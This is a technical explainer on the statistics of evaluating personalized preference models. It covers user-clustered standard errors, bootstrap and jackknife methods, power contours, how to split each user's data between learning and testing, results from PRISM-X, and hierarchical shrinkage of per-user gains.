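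Because all these users have the same number of comparisons, the evaluator can simply divide the standard deviation of the 200 users' observed gains (22.7 points) by √200, which again gives 1.60.

The size of the correction depends on the data. Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each math question in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

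Clustering by user also takes care of conversations and ratings. As MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, the method allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, provided that different clusters are independent. Clustering by conversation alone would miss what Ruth's conversations have in common, and the test would produce too many false alarms. (If the question is about Ruth's own gain, her conversations are the right clusters.)

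### The cluster bootstrap, step by step

The cluster bootstrap reaches the same result by simulation. For the 200 users, it works like this:

1. Score every held-out comparison +1, 0 or −1, and keep the scores grouped by user.
2. Draw 200 users at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some users come up twice or more, and about 37% don't come up at all.
3. Take all six scores of every user drawn. A user drawn twice counts twice.
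4. Calculate the average gain in this new sample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times and sort the results. The 95% interval runs from the 250th lowest to the 250th highest.

The interval is again about −0.1 to 6.1. If the evaluator redrew 1,200 single comparisons instead, the interval would narrow to about 0.5 to 5.5, because this method treats the data as if 1,200 people had each made one choice.

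Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. One advantage of bootstrapping is that the same steps work for quantities without a simple formula, such as the average gain of the worst-served 10% of users. The software library that Chandrahas describes can redraw whole clusters. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used bootstrapping to measure how fine-tuning, or further training, changes a model's behavior. Kaplan asked each question in six paraphrases and redrew whole questions, so the paraphrases didn't count as independent evidence.

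### When redrawing users fails

The cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of users. Qiu checked how often its 95% intervals contained the true score when the clusters were problem templates or software projects. For 100 math problems, the intervals contained it 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For 40 coding tasks, they contained it 91% of the time with eight projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With a single project, every redraw returns the same tasks, so the interval has zero width.

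If users' observed gains are normally distributed, a 95% interval from the cluster bootstrap covers the true average gain about 94% of the time with 40 users, as in Reddit TL;DR, but only about 90% of the time with ten, as in *EXACT*. A simple improvement is to use the clustered standard error with a cutoff from the *t* distribution, which allows for the small number of users and is 2.26 for ten users instead of 1.96. *Refined Cluster Robust Inference* (Gafarov and Ura, 2026) adjusts the cutoff for skewed and heavy-tailed data, and in its simulations the adjustment made a difference with as few as ten clusters.

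Another option is to borrow ρ from a larger study. When Qiu widened ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect estimated on separate data, coverage rose to between 93% and 98%, even with a single software project. But the borrowed value has to suit the new study, since ρ varied even among coding systems tested on the same tasks, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073.

Redrawing users is also less reliable when a few of them supply far more comparisons than the rest. If one person supplies a third of all comparisons, the result of each redraw depends heavily on how often that person is drawn. MacKinnon and colleagues expect standard methods to work well with 500 clusters of 10 to 50 observations, but not when a few clusters are far larger than the rest.

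The jackknife is more robust in this situation. It leaves out one user at a time and measures how much the average changes, which also shows whether a single person drives the result. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested such methods on 50 clusters sized in proportion to company incorporations in US states, which made the Delaware cluster far larger than the others. It found that the methods still performed remarkably well.

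Shared prompts break the assumption that users are independent. If every user judges responses to the same 20 prompts, a personalized model that happens to do well on one of them gains on many users at once. Resampling users doesn't change the prompts, so the interval only applies to those 20. With enough users, the interval can become very narrow even if 20 other prompts would give quite a different average.

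Two-way clustering addresses this. The evaluator adds the variance clustered by user to the variance clustered by prompt, then subtracts the variance clustered by user–prompt combination, which would otherwise be counted twice. MacKinnon and colleagues caution that the theory for two-way clustering is harder and still developing. Twenty prompts are also few clusters. The problem is smaller in PRISM, where people started their own conversations.

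### Should the evaluator redraw comparisons within users as well?

A two-level bootstrap, which redraws users and then redraws each user's comparisons, makes the interval too wide when each user supplies only a handful of comparisons. Observed gains differ between users partly because of chance in each person's six comparisons, so redrawing users already captures that noise, and redrawing comparisons adds it again. For the 200 users, the second step widens the interval from (−0.1, 6.1) to (−0.8, 6.8).

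The second step also estimates the noise badly. Redrawing comparisons produces no variation for the 34 users without a discordant comparison, because all six of their values are zero. For a user with two independent test pairs, redrawing gives only half the true variance on average. Both problems become negligible when each user supplies hundreds of comparisons.

Redrawing only within users instead estimates how much the average would change if the same 200 people supplied new comparisons. The evaluator should then redraw whole conversations, but the median PRISM user in PersonalRewardBench has only one or two conversations in the test data, which is too few to redraw.

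### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong check

Papers often give a separate interval for each model's accuracy, and readers check whether the two overlap, which can hide a clear gain. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,200 comparisons, have accuracies of 60% and 63%, and disagree on 8% of the comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the separate 95% intervals are 57.2% to 62.8% and 60.3% to 65.7%, which overlap. The 95% interval for the gain is 1.4 to 4.6 points, which is well above zero. Even with the design effect of 1.57 found for the 200 users, it would be 1.0 to 5.0 points.

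The bootstrap has to score both models on the same redrawn users and record the difference each time. Most of the variation in how hard the comparisons are affects both models equally, so it cancels in the difference. If the evaluator bootstraps each model separately and then combines the two intervals, the result still includes that variation.

Requiring that two 95% confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference in accuracy, even when the two models are tested on different people. If both accuracies have the same standard error, the intervals stop overlapping when the difference reaches 3.92 times that standard error, but the difference is already significant at the 5% level at 2.77 times.

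*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models near 50% accuracy, a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and about 8 in a paired one. If the evaluator also averages several answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points can be enough.

Wang also found that, for many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one model's accuracy. For a preference model that is right 60% of the time, *d* would be about 0.24. But Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and a personalized model that only slightly adjusts a generic one may well disagree with it less often.

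### Average user or average comparison?

When users supply different numbers of comparisons, the average gain over users can differ from the average over comparisons. Suppose ten heavy users have 60 held-out comparisons each and gain 12 points, while 90 light users have four each and gain nothing. The average gain is 1.2 points over users and 7.5 points over comparisons.

Both averages are valid. The average over users measures the gain a typical user can expect, and the average over comparisons measures the gain on a typical choice made on the service. The evaluator should decide which one matters before seeing the results, and calculate that average in every bootstrap redraw.

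The choice can change the average. Qiu found that drawing software projects with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each had, lowered average scores on a coding benchmark by 3 to 4 points.

The rule for making pairs also affects the weights. If the evaluator takes every possible pair, as Ryan and colleagues did, an opening turn with four answers can count six times as much as a later turn with two.

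### What reruns and training seeds leave out

An average gain could have come out differently for three main reasons:

| Source of variation | What could have been different | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples | Retrain the models with several seeds |
| Test comparisons | The conversations in which each user was tested | Redraw conversations within users |
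| Sample of users | The people who took part | Redraw whole users, which also captures the noise from test comparisons |

Published error bars often cover only one of these sources, or none of them. Ryan and colleagues provide a useful contrast. Their method, SynthesizeMe, writes a short description of a user from past choices and gives it to a language model, which then predicts the user's other choices. They tested it and a version without user information on PRISM, and calculated two kinds of 95% interval:

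| Models making the predictions | Accuracy on PRISM | Interval | What the evaluators repeated or redrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models | 55% to 57% | ±0.33 to ±0.44 points | Five runs |
| Three Llama models | 51% to 58% | about ±1.25 points | Test data, by bootstrap |

The intervals from reruns are only about a third as wide, although the accuracies are similar. They show how much the average result would change if somebody reran the same system on the same test data. They don't measure variation between training seeds, because nobody retrained the Qwen models between runs. Using 20 runs instead of five would make these intervals roughly half as wide without adding any users or comparisons.

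The bootstrapped intervals are probably too narrow as well. At 55% accuracy, about 6,200 independent predictions would give an interval of ±1.24 points, so the bootstrap probably resampled individual predictions instead of users. The trained reward models in the same table have intervals of about ±1.7 points, which correspond to only about 3,000 predictions. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the language models judged every pair twice, perhaps once in each order, and the bootstrap treated the two judgments as separate data. If the two judgments always agreed, the correct interval would be about ±1.75 points, before accounting for the grouping of predictions by user. Both kinds of interval also apply to the accuracy of one system, not to the gain from personalization.

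Wang calls the variation between reruns prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Measuring prediction noise can't replace measuring data noise. Suppose two models always give the same answers when rerun, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other 52. Reruns would give both scores an error of zero, but a different set of 100 questions could easily change either score by five, so the second model isn't reliably better. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, advises treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

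The effect of the training seed should be measured separately because a different seed can change many predictions at once. Kaplan fine-tuned a model twice on the same harmful medical advice with different seeds, and its rate of acceptable answers on one set of questions fell by 12.1 and 12.4 points. Those results differ by only 0.3 points, while the intervals from redrawing the questions ran from about 8 to 16 points. Two seeds are too few to estimate seed variation well, but here the choice of questions clearly mattered more.

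Whether seed variation belongs in the error bar depends on the claim. It can be left out of a claim about one trained model that a company is about to release, but a claim that a training method works should include it. Suppose that the average gain has a clustered standard error of 1.6 points and varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The combined standard error is √(1.6² + 1²), or 1.9 points, for one training run, and 1.7 points for an average over five. Further runs would barely help, because the uncertainty about users remains. (How many users to recruit is the subject of the next section.)

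If a language model makes the predictions or judges the answers, the choice of model and the wording of its instructions are further sources of error. Messing found that ordinary standard errors for safety and ideology ratings were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for such choices.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the error that comes from using one judge and one wording. In Messing's simulation with Chatbot Arena data, 95% intervals based on a single judge and wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one setup. When a personalized and a generic model are scored by the same judge, part of this error should cancel in the difference, so Messing's correction can't be used as a fixed factor to widen every interval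 for a gain. Miller's factor of three can't be used that way either, because it comes from groups of related questions. An evaluator has to estimate the effect of clustering from the users' own paired differences.

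## Is it better to recruit more users or collect more comparisons from each?

For a fixed total number of comparisons, spreading them across as many users as possible gives the most precise estimate of the average gain. But recruiting a new user usually costs more than collecting another comparison from an existing one, and a personalized model has to learn from some of each user's comparisons before the evaluator can test it on the rest. Under plausible costs, the best design has a few hundred users with a few tens of test comparisons each. Numbers without a named source are again calculations under the stated assumptions.

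### The variance of an average gain

Suppose *J* users supply *n* test comparisons each. Ruth's observed gain can differ from the population average because her true gain is unusual, or because chance moved her result. The variance of true gains is the between-user variance, τ² (tau squared). The variance due to chance is (*d* − *g*²)/*n*, the square of the standard error used for Ruth earlier. The two are unrelated, so they add up, and averaging over *J* independent users divides the sum by *J*:

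variance of the average gain = (τ² + (*d* − *g*²)/*n*) / *J*

The minimum detectable gain is 2.80 times the square root of this. (The exact formula also subtracts τ² from *d* − *g*², but this hardly changes the results below.)

PersonalRewardBench has 378 PRISM users in its test group, and the median PRISM user has 22 pairs. Suppose an evaluator tests on half of these, so that *n* = 11, and assume that *d* = 0.2 and that true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points (τ = 0.05). For a small average gain, *g*² is negligible, and the variance is

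(0.0025 + 0.2/11) / 378 = 0.0000547

The standard error is 0.74 points, and the minimum detectable average gain is 2.1 points. For any one of these users, an exact test on 11 comparisons would fail to detect even a 20-point gain, the largest possible when *d* = 0.2, about 99% of the time.

The example uses 11 pairs per user, but the benchmark tests on about seven, which raises the minimum to 2.5 points. If pairs from the same conversation are related as in the earlier example, with a design effect of 2.02, the chance part of the variance about doubles and the minimum with 11 pairs rises to 2.9 points.

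Collecting more comparisons per user reduces only the chance part of the variance, while recruiting more users reduces both parts. Even with unlimited comparisons per user, the minimum detectable gain would be 0.7 points for the 378 PRISM users and 2.2 points for the 40 annotators in Reddit TL;DR. If *d* and τ are the same in both datasets, the 75,000 held-out pairs from Reddit TL;DR measure an average gain slightly less precisely than the 4,158 pairs from PRISM.

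Spreading the 4,158 comparisons over 2,079 users, with two each, would lower the minimum detectable gain only from 2.1 to 2.0 points. Concentrating them on 42 users, with 99 each, would raise it to 2.9 points, or to 4.7 if τ is 10 points instead of 5.

### How many comparisons per user are cheapest?

Suppose that recruiting a user costs as much as *r* comparisons. A study then costs *J*(*r* + *n*), measured in comparisons, so a budget of *B* pays for *J* = *B*/(*r* + *n*) users. Substituting this into the variance, and writing *s*² for *d* − *g*², gives

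(*r* + *n*)(τ² + *s*²/*n*) / *B* = (*r*τ² + *s*² + *n*τ² + *rs*²/*n*) / *B*

Only *n*τ² and *rs*²/*n* depend on *n*. One grows with *n* and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

*n* = √(*r* × *s*²/τ²)

If a new user costs $5 and a comparison costs $0.50, *r* is 10. With *d* = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, *s*²/τ² is 80, and the cheapest design has √(10 × 80), or about 28, test comparisons per user.

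This assumes the model is already personalized to each user. If each user must first supply 20 comparisons for training, those are part of the cost of adding a user. Then *r* is 30, and the best number of test comparisons per user rises to about 49. The table shows what $10,000 buys in each case.

| Test comparisons per user | Users (learning data already exist) | Minimum detectable average gain | Users (20 learning comparisons each) | Minimum detectable average gain |
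|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,667 | 2.2 points | 625 | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 1,333 | 1.6 points | 571 | 2.4 points |
| 11 | 952 | 1.3 points | 488 | 1.8 points |
| 28 | 526 | 1.2 points | 345 | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 333 | 1.2 points | 250 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 182 | 1.4 points | 154 | 1.5 points |
| 200 | 95 | 1.7 points | 87 | 1.8 points |

Near the best design, the exact number of comparisons per user matters little, which helps because the evaluator has to guess τ in advance (a later section explains how to estimate it). If learning data already exist and τ is really 10 points, the best number is 14 rather than 28, but using 28 only raises the minimum detectable gain from 1.5 to 1.6 points. Collecting very few comparisons per user is the worse mistake, particularly when every user also has to supply learning data.

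As with a single user, the evaluator can save much more by asking only about pairs on which the two models disagree. The chance part of the variance then falls from about *d*/*n* to *d*²/*n*. For 378 users with 11 such comparisons each, this lowers the minimum detectable gain from 2.1 points to 1.1.

The formula treats a person's first and fiftieth comparisons as equally informative, but the fiftieth may be less informative if people get tired or answer carelessly. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) analyzes the same choice for surveys, between recruiting more respondents and asking each one more questions. It cautions that the value of extra questions depends on how validly and reliably they measure the outcome.

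A study's budget can also be too small if its planning ignores that the same person makes several judgments. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that did and did not track how a rater behaves across items. When the simulations tracked this, significant results required a larger budget, and on one dataset the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

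### Power contours

An evaluator can plot every combination of users and comparisons that gives the same power. The resulting curve is called a power contour. This table gives points on the 80% contour for an average gain of 2 points, with *d* = 0.2:

| Test comparisons per user | Users needed if τ is 5 points | Users needed if τ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,008 | 2,155 |
| 5 | 833 | 980 |
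| 11 | 405 | 552 |
| 20 | 245 | 392 |
| 50 | 127 | 275 |
| 100 | 88 | 235 |
| Unlimited | 49 | 196 |

When each user supplies few comparisons, adding a few more per user replaces hundreds of users. As comparisons per user increase, the contour becomes almost vertical (with users on the horizontal axis), and further comparisons replace very few users. Below 49 users, or 196 if τ is 10 points, no number of comparisons is enough. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found a similar limit for benchmarks scored by language models. If there are too few judges, adding test items can't make the scores as reliable as the evaluator wants.

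In *Power contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019) recommend such plots for psychology and neuroscience, where researchers choose how many people to test and how many trials to give each person. Their variance formula has the same two parts. They reanalyzed data from experiments on reaction times, vision, gambling and brain activity. In every experiment, single trials from one person varied more than true averages did across people. The ratio of the two standard deviations ranged from 1.3 to about 16. In the PRISM example it is √0.2/0.05, or about 9.

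Their gambling data are the closest to preference data because every trial is a choice. The 504 participants each drew 100 cards from four decks, two of which paid better than the others. Going from 5 to 40 choices per person cut the number of people needed from about 400 to 200, but going from 40 to 100 made little further difference.

The same data show a risk of long sessions. People started out preferring the bad decks and switched as they learned. When Baker and colleagues kept the choices in their original order, power was high after 40 choices, fell almost to zero at around 60 because the early and late preferences canceled out, and was back at 80% by about 80. The same problem could arise if a user's taste changes during a long study.

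Baker's team also provides an online tool that finds the cheapest point on a contour for a given recruitment cost, measured in trials. They advise using it cautiously because studies have different constraints.

### Estimating power by simulation

The formula assumes that all users supply the same number of comparisons, that those comparisons are independent once we know the user's true gain, and that the average gain is roughly normally distributed. Real studies often violate all three assumptions. Card and colleagues recommend simulation for such cases: invent data with a known effect many times, and count how often the planned test finds it. For an average per-user gain, the steps are:

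1. Choose the number of users, the average gain, τ and *d*. Give users realistic numbers of conversations and comparisons, such as those of randomly chosen PRISM users.
2. Draw a true gain *g* for each user from a distribution with the chosen average and standard deviation, keeping every gain between −*d* and *d*.
3. For each comparison, let the personalized model win with probability (*d* + *g*)/2 and lose with probability (*d* − *g*)/2. Otherwise the models agree. To make comparisons within a conversation related, shift *g* up or down by a random amount for each conversation.
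4. Analyze the invented data exactly as planned for the real data, for example with a clustered standard error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times. The power is the share of runs with a significant result in the right direction.
6. Change the number of users or comparisons and start again.

An estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points with 200 simulation runs and 1.3 points with 1,000. Mulay, Lane and Hennes (2022), in *POWERGRAPH*, put the usual number of runs at 200 to 1,000 for each design. The total number of runs grows quickly if the evaluator tries every combination of assumptions. In their example, seven predictors with 11 possible values each, plus 11 sample sizes, give 11⁸ combinations, or about 214 million. They trained a neural network to predict most of the results from a small share of the simulations. A study of per-user gains has only a few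 unknowns, so trying low, middle and high values of each is usually enough.

Simulating a study's power requires more assumptions when people give ratings than when they make choices. Card's team needed seven numbers to simulate studies in which people rate text, including how much raters differ in general and how much the difference between models varies from rater to rater. The variance of that difference across raters corresponds to τ². Setting it to zero will make the simulation overestimate the power of a study with few raters.

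An evaluator who already has a large dataset can, as Baker's team did, draw random subsets of users and comparisons from it instead of generating synthetic data. This preserves the real relations between comparisons, but it treats the gain observed in that dataset as the true one.

Small pilot studies have the same weakness. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) suggests collecting 30 to 100 judgments first and using the observed win rate to calculate how many are needed. In one of its examples, a model wins 56% of 50 judgments, which implies that 731 are needed for 90% power. But the 95% interval for that win rate is about 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be below 100 or practically unlimited. A pilot is more useful for estimating *d* and the cost of each comparison. The evaluator can then choose the smallest gain that would matter in practice.

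Lee also proved that when all kinds of prompts are about equally informative, no way of dividing judgments among them makes it much easier to detect a small difference. Asking only about pairs on which the models disagree is an exception, because these comparisons are more informative and the evaluator can identify them in advance.

### Splitting a user's data between learning and testing

We can use each of Ruth's comparisons for learning or testing, but not both. Learning from more of them should increase the true gain but leaves fewer to measure it with.

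Suppose that each of 378 users has 22 comparisons, and that a model which has learned from *m* of them has a true average gain of 5*m*/(*m* + 20) points. This invented learning curve approaches 5 points and is halfway there at 20 comparisons. With *d* = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, the power to detect the average gain is:

| Comparisons for learning | Comparisons for testing | True average gain | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
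| 5 | 17 | 1.0 points | 37% |
| 11 | 11 | 1.8 points | 67% |
| 15 | 7 | 2.1 points | 66% |
| 20 | 2 | 2.5 points | 33% |

An even split works well here, but each row shows the gain after a different number of learning comparisons, from five in the first row to 20 in the last. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without that number.

Researchers have handled this shortage differently. Cai and colleagues kept 1,287 PRISM users with an average of six conversations each and split each user's data in half, leaving about three conversations for learning and three for testing. Ryan and colleagues often had only 5 to 15 pairs per user for learning, and had to hold out some of these to check what their method inferred about the user. *Drift* (2025) used PRISM only as a qualitative benchmark, partly because no one in the dataset has more than 50 examples, which is too few to build a reliable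 reference model of a person's taste.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns a new user's preferences from one set of prompts and tests on another. It adds synthetic annotations to PRISM until every prompt has 50 preferences. This makes the data much denser, but the synthetic preferences have the same limitation as simulated users.

Cross-validation within each user makes better use of scarce data. The evaluator divides Ruth's comparisons into five groups, personalizes the model on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been tested once. All 22 comparisons are then used for testing, and each prediction comes from a model trained on about 18 others. If the 22 test results were independent, power in the example would rise from 67% to about 99%. The real improvement is smaller because the five models share most of their training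 data, so their errors are correlated.

When estimating the average gain, clustering by user accounts for the correlation among each user's comparisons. Any part of the model that all users share should be trained on data from people outside the test group, because otherwise it may already have learned from the test choices.

The groups must also contain only whole conversations, because Ruth's preference in one pair can follow from other pairs in the same rating. The median PRISM user in PersonalRewardBench has five conversations, so each of five groups would contain one conversation.

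Cross-validation has other limits. It uses later choices to predict earlier ones, which a real service can't do, and the result may be misleading if Ruth's taste changes. It also requires personalizing the model five times per user, or 1,890 times for 378 users. Each time, the evaluator has to repeat every decision based on the user's data, such as choosing examples for a prompt, without looking at the test group. Cross-validation also doesn't create new data about Ruth, and 22 comparisons are still far too few to detect a 5-point gain for her alone.

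### PRISM-X: testing personalized models on returning users

If people whose choices trained a model come back later, all their new choices can be used for testing. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years after the original study. It compared chatbots, so its results show which chatbot's answers people prefer rather than how accurately a preference model predicts their choices, but the statistical problem is the same.

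Each participant tested four chatbots:

- a generic one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as released by Meta
- a pooled one, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the preferences of all PRISM participants together
- a personalized one, fine-tuned on the same data but with a learned code for each participant
- a prompted one, a Llama model that received a written description of the participant

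The experiment had four trials, each on a different subject: anything the participant liked, personal values, a controversial issue and emotional wellbeing. In each trial, the participant wrote an opening message, saw the four models' answers side by side and picked a favorite. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and stated how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. The models appeared in random positions under anonymous labels that changed from trial to trial.

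Fine-tuning helped. On average, participants rated the personalized model 5.8 points above the generic one and the pooled model 4.3 points above it, so about three quarters of the improvement required no knowledge of the individual. The prompted model scored 3.6 points below the generic one, largely because its answers were shorter.

The difference between the personalized and the pooled model was much less certain:

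| Outcome | Personalized compared with pooled | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite opening answer | 31.8% against 28.5% of trials | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Ranked first after the conversation | 6% higher odds (calc.) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Full ranking of all four models | 7% higher odds (calc.) | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Weekly subscription | $0.10 more | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 1.46 points higher | 0.031 | 0.035 |

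Only the rating is significant after the p-values are corrected for comparing several pairs of models. All five outcomes favor the personalized model, but they come from the same people and conversations, so they aren't five independent confirmations.

The rankings are compatible with a small advantage for personalization, which the study had little power to detect, so we can't conclude that personalization affects ratings but not rankings. Kirk and colleagues estimate that participants ranked the personalized model above the pooled one 51% of the time. If that is the true rate, Lee's formula requires about 26,000 independent judgments for 90% power, and the study had roughly 2,100 trials.

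Finer scales help because they discard less information. A participant who rates two models 90 and 40 and one who rates them 71 and 70 both prefer the same model, but their ratings also show how strongly. If rating differences are normally distributed, keeping only the direction of each difference requires about 57% more trials for the same power. A choice of one favorite out of four discards even more. In about 40% of trials, participants chose neither the personalized nor the pooled model as their favorite opening answer, so those choices don't show which of the two they preferred.

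Yet a finer scale also registers disturbances that have nothing to do with personalization. Technical failures affected about 7% of conversations, and the pooled model had more of them than the others. A failure on the first turn lowered a rating by about 56 points, so the estimated advantage depends heavily on how the analysis treats failures:

| Treatment of technical failures | Advantage of the personalized model in ratings (calc.) |
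|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.0 points |
| Statistical adjustment for early and late failures (main analysis) | 1.5 points |
| Remove every trial with a failure | 0.7 points |
| Remove every participant who had a failure | 0.4 points |

Kirk's team chose the statistical adjustment because it fitted the data best among the methods that kept the full sample. But without the trials that had a failure, the rating advantage is about as large as its standard error, so it is no longer significant. The difference in first choices hardly changes without those trials. The rating result is therefore weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, even though that p-value is the smallest in the table.

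The standard error of the ratings may also be too small, because the statistical model allowed some participants to give higher ratings in general but didn't allow the benefit of personalization to differ between them. If true benefits had a standard deviation of 10 rating points across participants, the standard error would rise from 0.68 to about 0.77 and the p-value from 0.031 to about 0.06. On the other hand, the standard error may be too large, because the statistical model ignores anything that raises or lowers all four ratings in a trial together. Calculating the difference between the two models' ratings in each trial and clustering by participant would deal with both problems.

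More trials per person would have been the practical way to increase power, since only people with PRISM histories could test a model personalized to them. If the true benefit varies across people with a standard deviation of 5 rating points, doubling the trials from four to eight each would lower the minimum detectable difference from about 2 points to just under 1.5. Doubling the number of participants would lower it to 1.4, but 1,060 of the original 1,500 people would have had to return.

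Simulated participants can't replace real ones when the difference is this small. Kirk's team had GPT-4o simulate each participant, and when it judged the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personalized one. GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite in 40% of trials. The participants' own ratings and rankings, collected minutes apart, agreed on the favorite in only 69% of trials.

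Four trials are too few to show which participants benefit from personalization. A participant who picks the personalized model as favorite in all four might have done so by chance. If everyone had the same 31.8% chance of picking it in each trial, about five of the 530 participants would pick it every time and about 115 would never pick it. The ratings aren't precise enough either. A participant's rating difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 31 points across trials, so the minimum detectable difference for one person over four trials is at least 43 points on the 100-point scale.

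## How can one user's gain be estimated with help from the others?

Most users supply too few comparisons to estimate their gain from those alone, but the combined results of several hundred users show which gains are plausible. A hierarchical model uses these results as the prior for each user, so its estimate of Ruth's gain depends on both her own choices and other users' gains. With only 15 comparisons from Ruth, the other users' gains have far more weight, and a raw gain of 20 points becomes an estimate of about 5. Numbers without a named source are calculations under the stated assumptions.

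### How far to pull a raw gain toward the average

The model has two levels. Each user's true gain *g* comes from a population distribution with mean μ (mu) and variance τ². The observed gain *ĝ* differs from *g* by chance, with variance *V*, which is about *d*/*n* when gains are small.

An evaluator could take every *ĝ* at face value, which statisticians call no pooling, or give every user the estimate μ, which they call complete pooling. Partial pooling, or shrinkage, is a compromise:

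estimate = μ + *w*(*ĝ* − μ)

The best weight *w* balances two errors. The estimate contains a fraction *w* of the noise in the user's own data, which adds *w*²*V* to the expected squared error. It also leaves out a fraction 1 − *w* of whatever makes the user different from the average, which adds (1 − *w*)²τ². The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

2*wV* − 2(1 − *w*)τ² = 0, which gives *w* = τ² / (τ² + *V*)

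Suppose the average gain is 2 points, τ is 5 points and *d* is 0.2. For a user with 15 comparisons, *V* is 0.2/15, or 0.0133, and *w* is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0133), or 0.158. If the personalized model won three comparisons and lost none, the raw gain is 20 points and the shrunken estimate is 2 + 0.158 × 18, or 4.8 points. True gains would average 4.8 points among all users with a raw gain of 20 points, because most of them were lucky.

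If true gains are normally distributed, the 95% interval for this user runs from −4 to +14 points. The probability that the user gains at all is 85%, up from 66% before the first comparison. Ruth's raw gain of 10 points, from 20 comparisons with *d* = 0.3, would shrink to 3.1 points.

The table shows how the weight grows with the number of comparisons. The typical error is the root of the expected squared error.

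| Comparisons from the user | Weight if τ is 5 points | Typical error | Weight if τ is 10 points | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 points | 0 | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 0.02 | 4.9 points | 0.09 | 9.5 points |
| 7 | 0.08 | 4.8 points | 0.26 | 8.6 points |
| 15 | 0.16 | 4.6 points | 0.43 | 7.6 points |
| 80 | 0.50 | 3.5 points | 0.80 | 4.5 points |
| 1,875 | 0.96 | 1.0 point | 0.99 | 1.0 point |

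The weight reaches one half when *n* equals *d*/τ². If τ is 5 points, the other users' data therefore provide as much information as 80 of the user's own comparisons.

A raw gain from 15 comparisons has a typical error of 11.5 points, and shrinkage cuts it to 4.6. Ignoring the user's choices and reporting the population average would give a typical error of 5.0, so almost all of the improvement comes from the other users, and the user's own 15 comparisons reduce the error by only 0.4 points more.

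The evaluator should calculate *V* from the average *d* across users. About 3.5% of users with 15 comparisons will have no discordant comparison, so their own data would give a *V* of zero, and their observed gain of zero would count as perfectly measured. *V* also has to account for related comparisons. The design effect of 2.02 from the earlier example lowers the weight for 15 comparisons from 0.16 to 0.08.

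Empirical Bayes estimates μ and τ² from the users' data and then treats them as known. A fully Bayesian analysis gives them priors too. In both cases, the shrunken estimates vary less than the true gains, so we can't find how many users benefit just by counting estimates, as the next section explains.

### A model for right and wrong predictions

The formula above treats observed gains as roughly normal, which is crude for a user with three discordant comparisons. A multilevel logistic model works directly with right and wrong predictions. Each comparison appears in the data twice, once for each preference model, and the log-odds of a correct prediction (the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) are a sum of terms:

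| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| Constant | The generic model's average accuracy |
| Model | The average gain from personalization |
| User | How easy this user's choices are for both models |
| Prompt | How easy the prompt is for both models |
| Model by user | How much this user's gain differs from the average |

The user, prompt and model-by-user terms each come from a normal distribution whose spread the analysis estimates. The spread of the model-by-user terms is τ on the log-odds scale. If a prompt leads to several comparisons, each comparison also needs its own term, because both models are tested on the same pair of answers. If many users judge the same prompts, the analysis should also include a model-by-prompt term.

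Leaving out the model-by-user term means assuming that everyone gains equally. Published analyses often make a similar assumption. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares strategies for combining human and AI judgments, and one of its models has a term for each case but none that lets a strategy's effect differ between cases. Such a model may be adequate for estimating an average gain, but it can't estimate an individual one.

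Evaluators who only need the gains can reduce each user's data to two counts, the number of discordant comparisons and the number of those that the personalized model won. The user and prompt terms affect both models equally, so they cancel on a discordant comparison. The log-odds that the personalized model wins then equal the average gain plus the user's own deviation.

A worked example by the developers of Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, uses data of this form. It estimates the hit rates of 18 baseball players from 45 turns at bat each, early in the 1970 season, and checks the estimates against the rest of the season. One version of the model draws the players' rates from a beta distribution, and the other draws their log-odds from a normal distribution.

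| Estimate | Typical error for the 18 players (calc.) | Estimate for Roberto Clemente, who hit 34.6% in the rest of the season |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 6.9 points | 40% |
| Partial pooling, beta distribution | 4.1 points | 32% |
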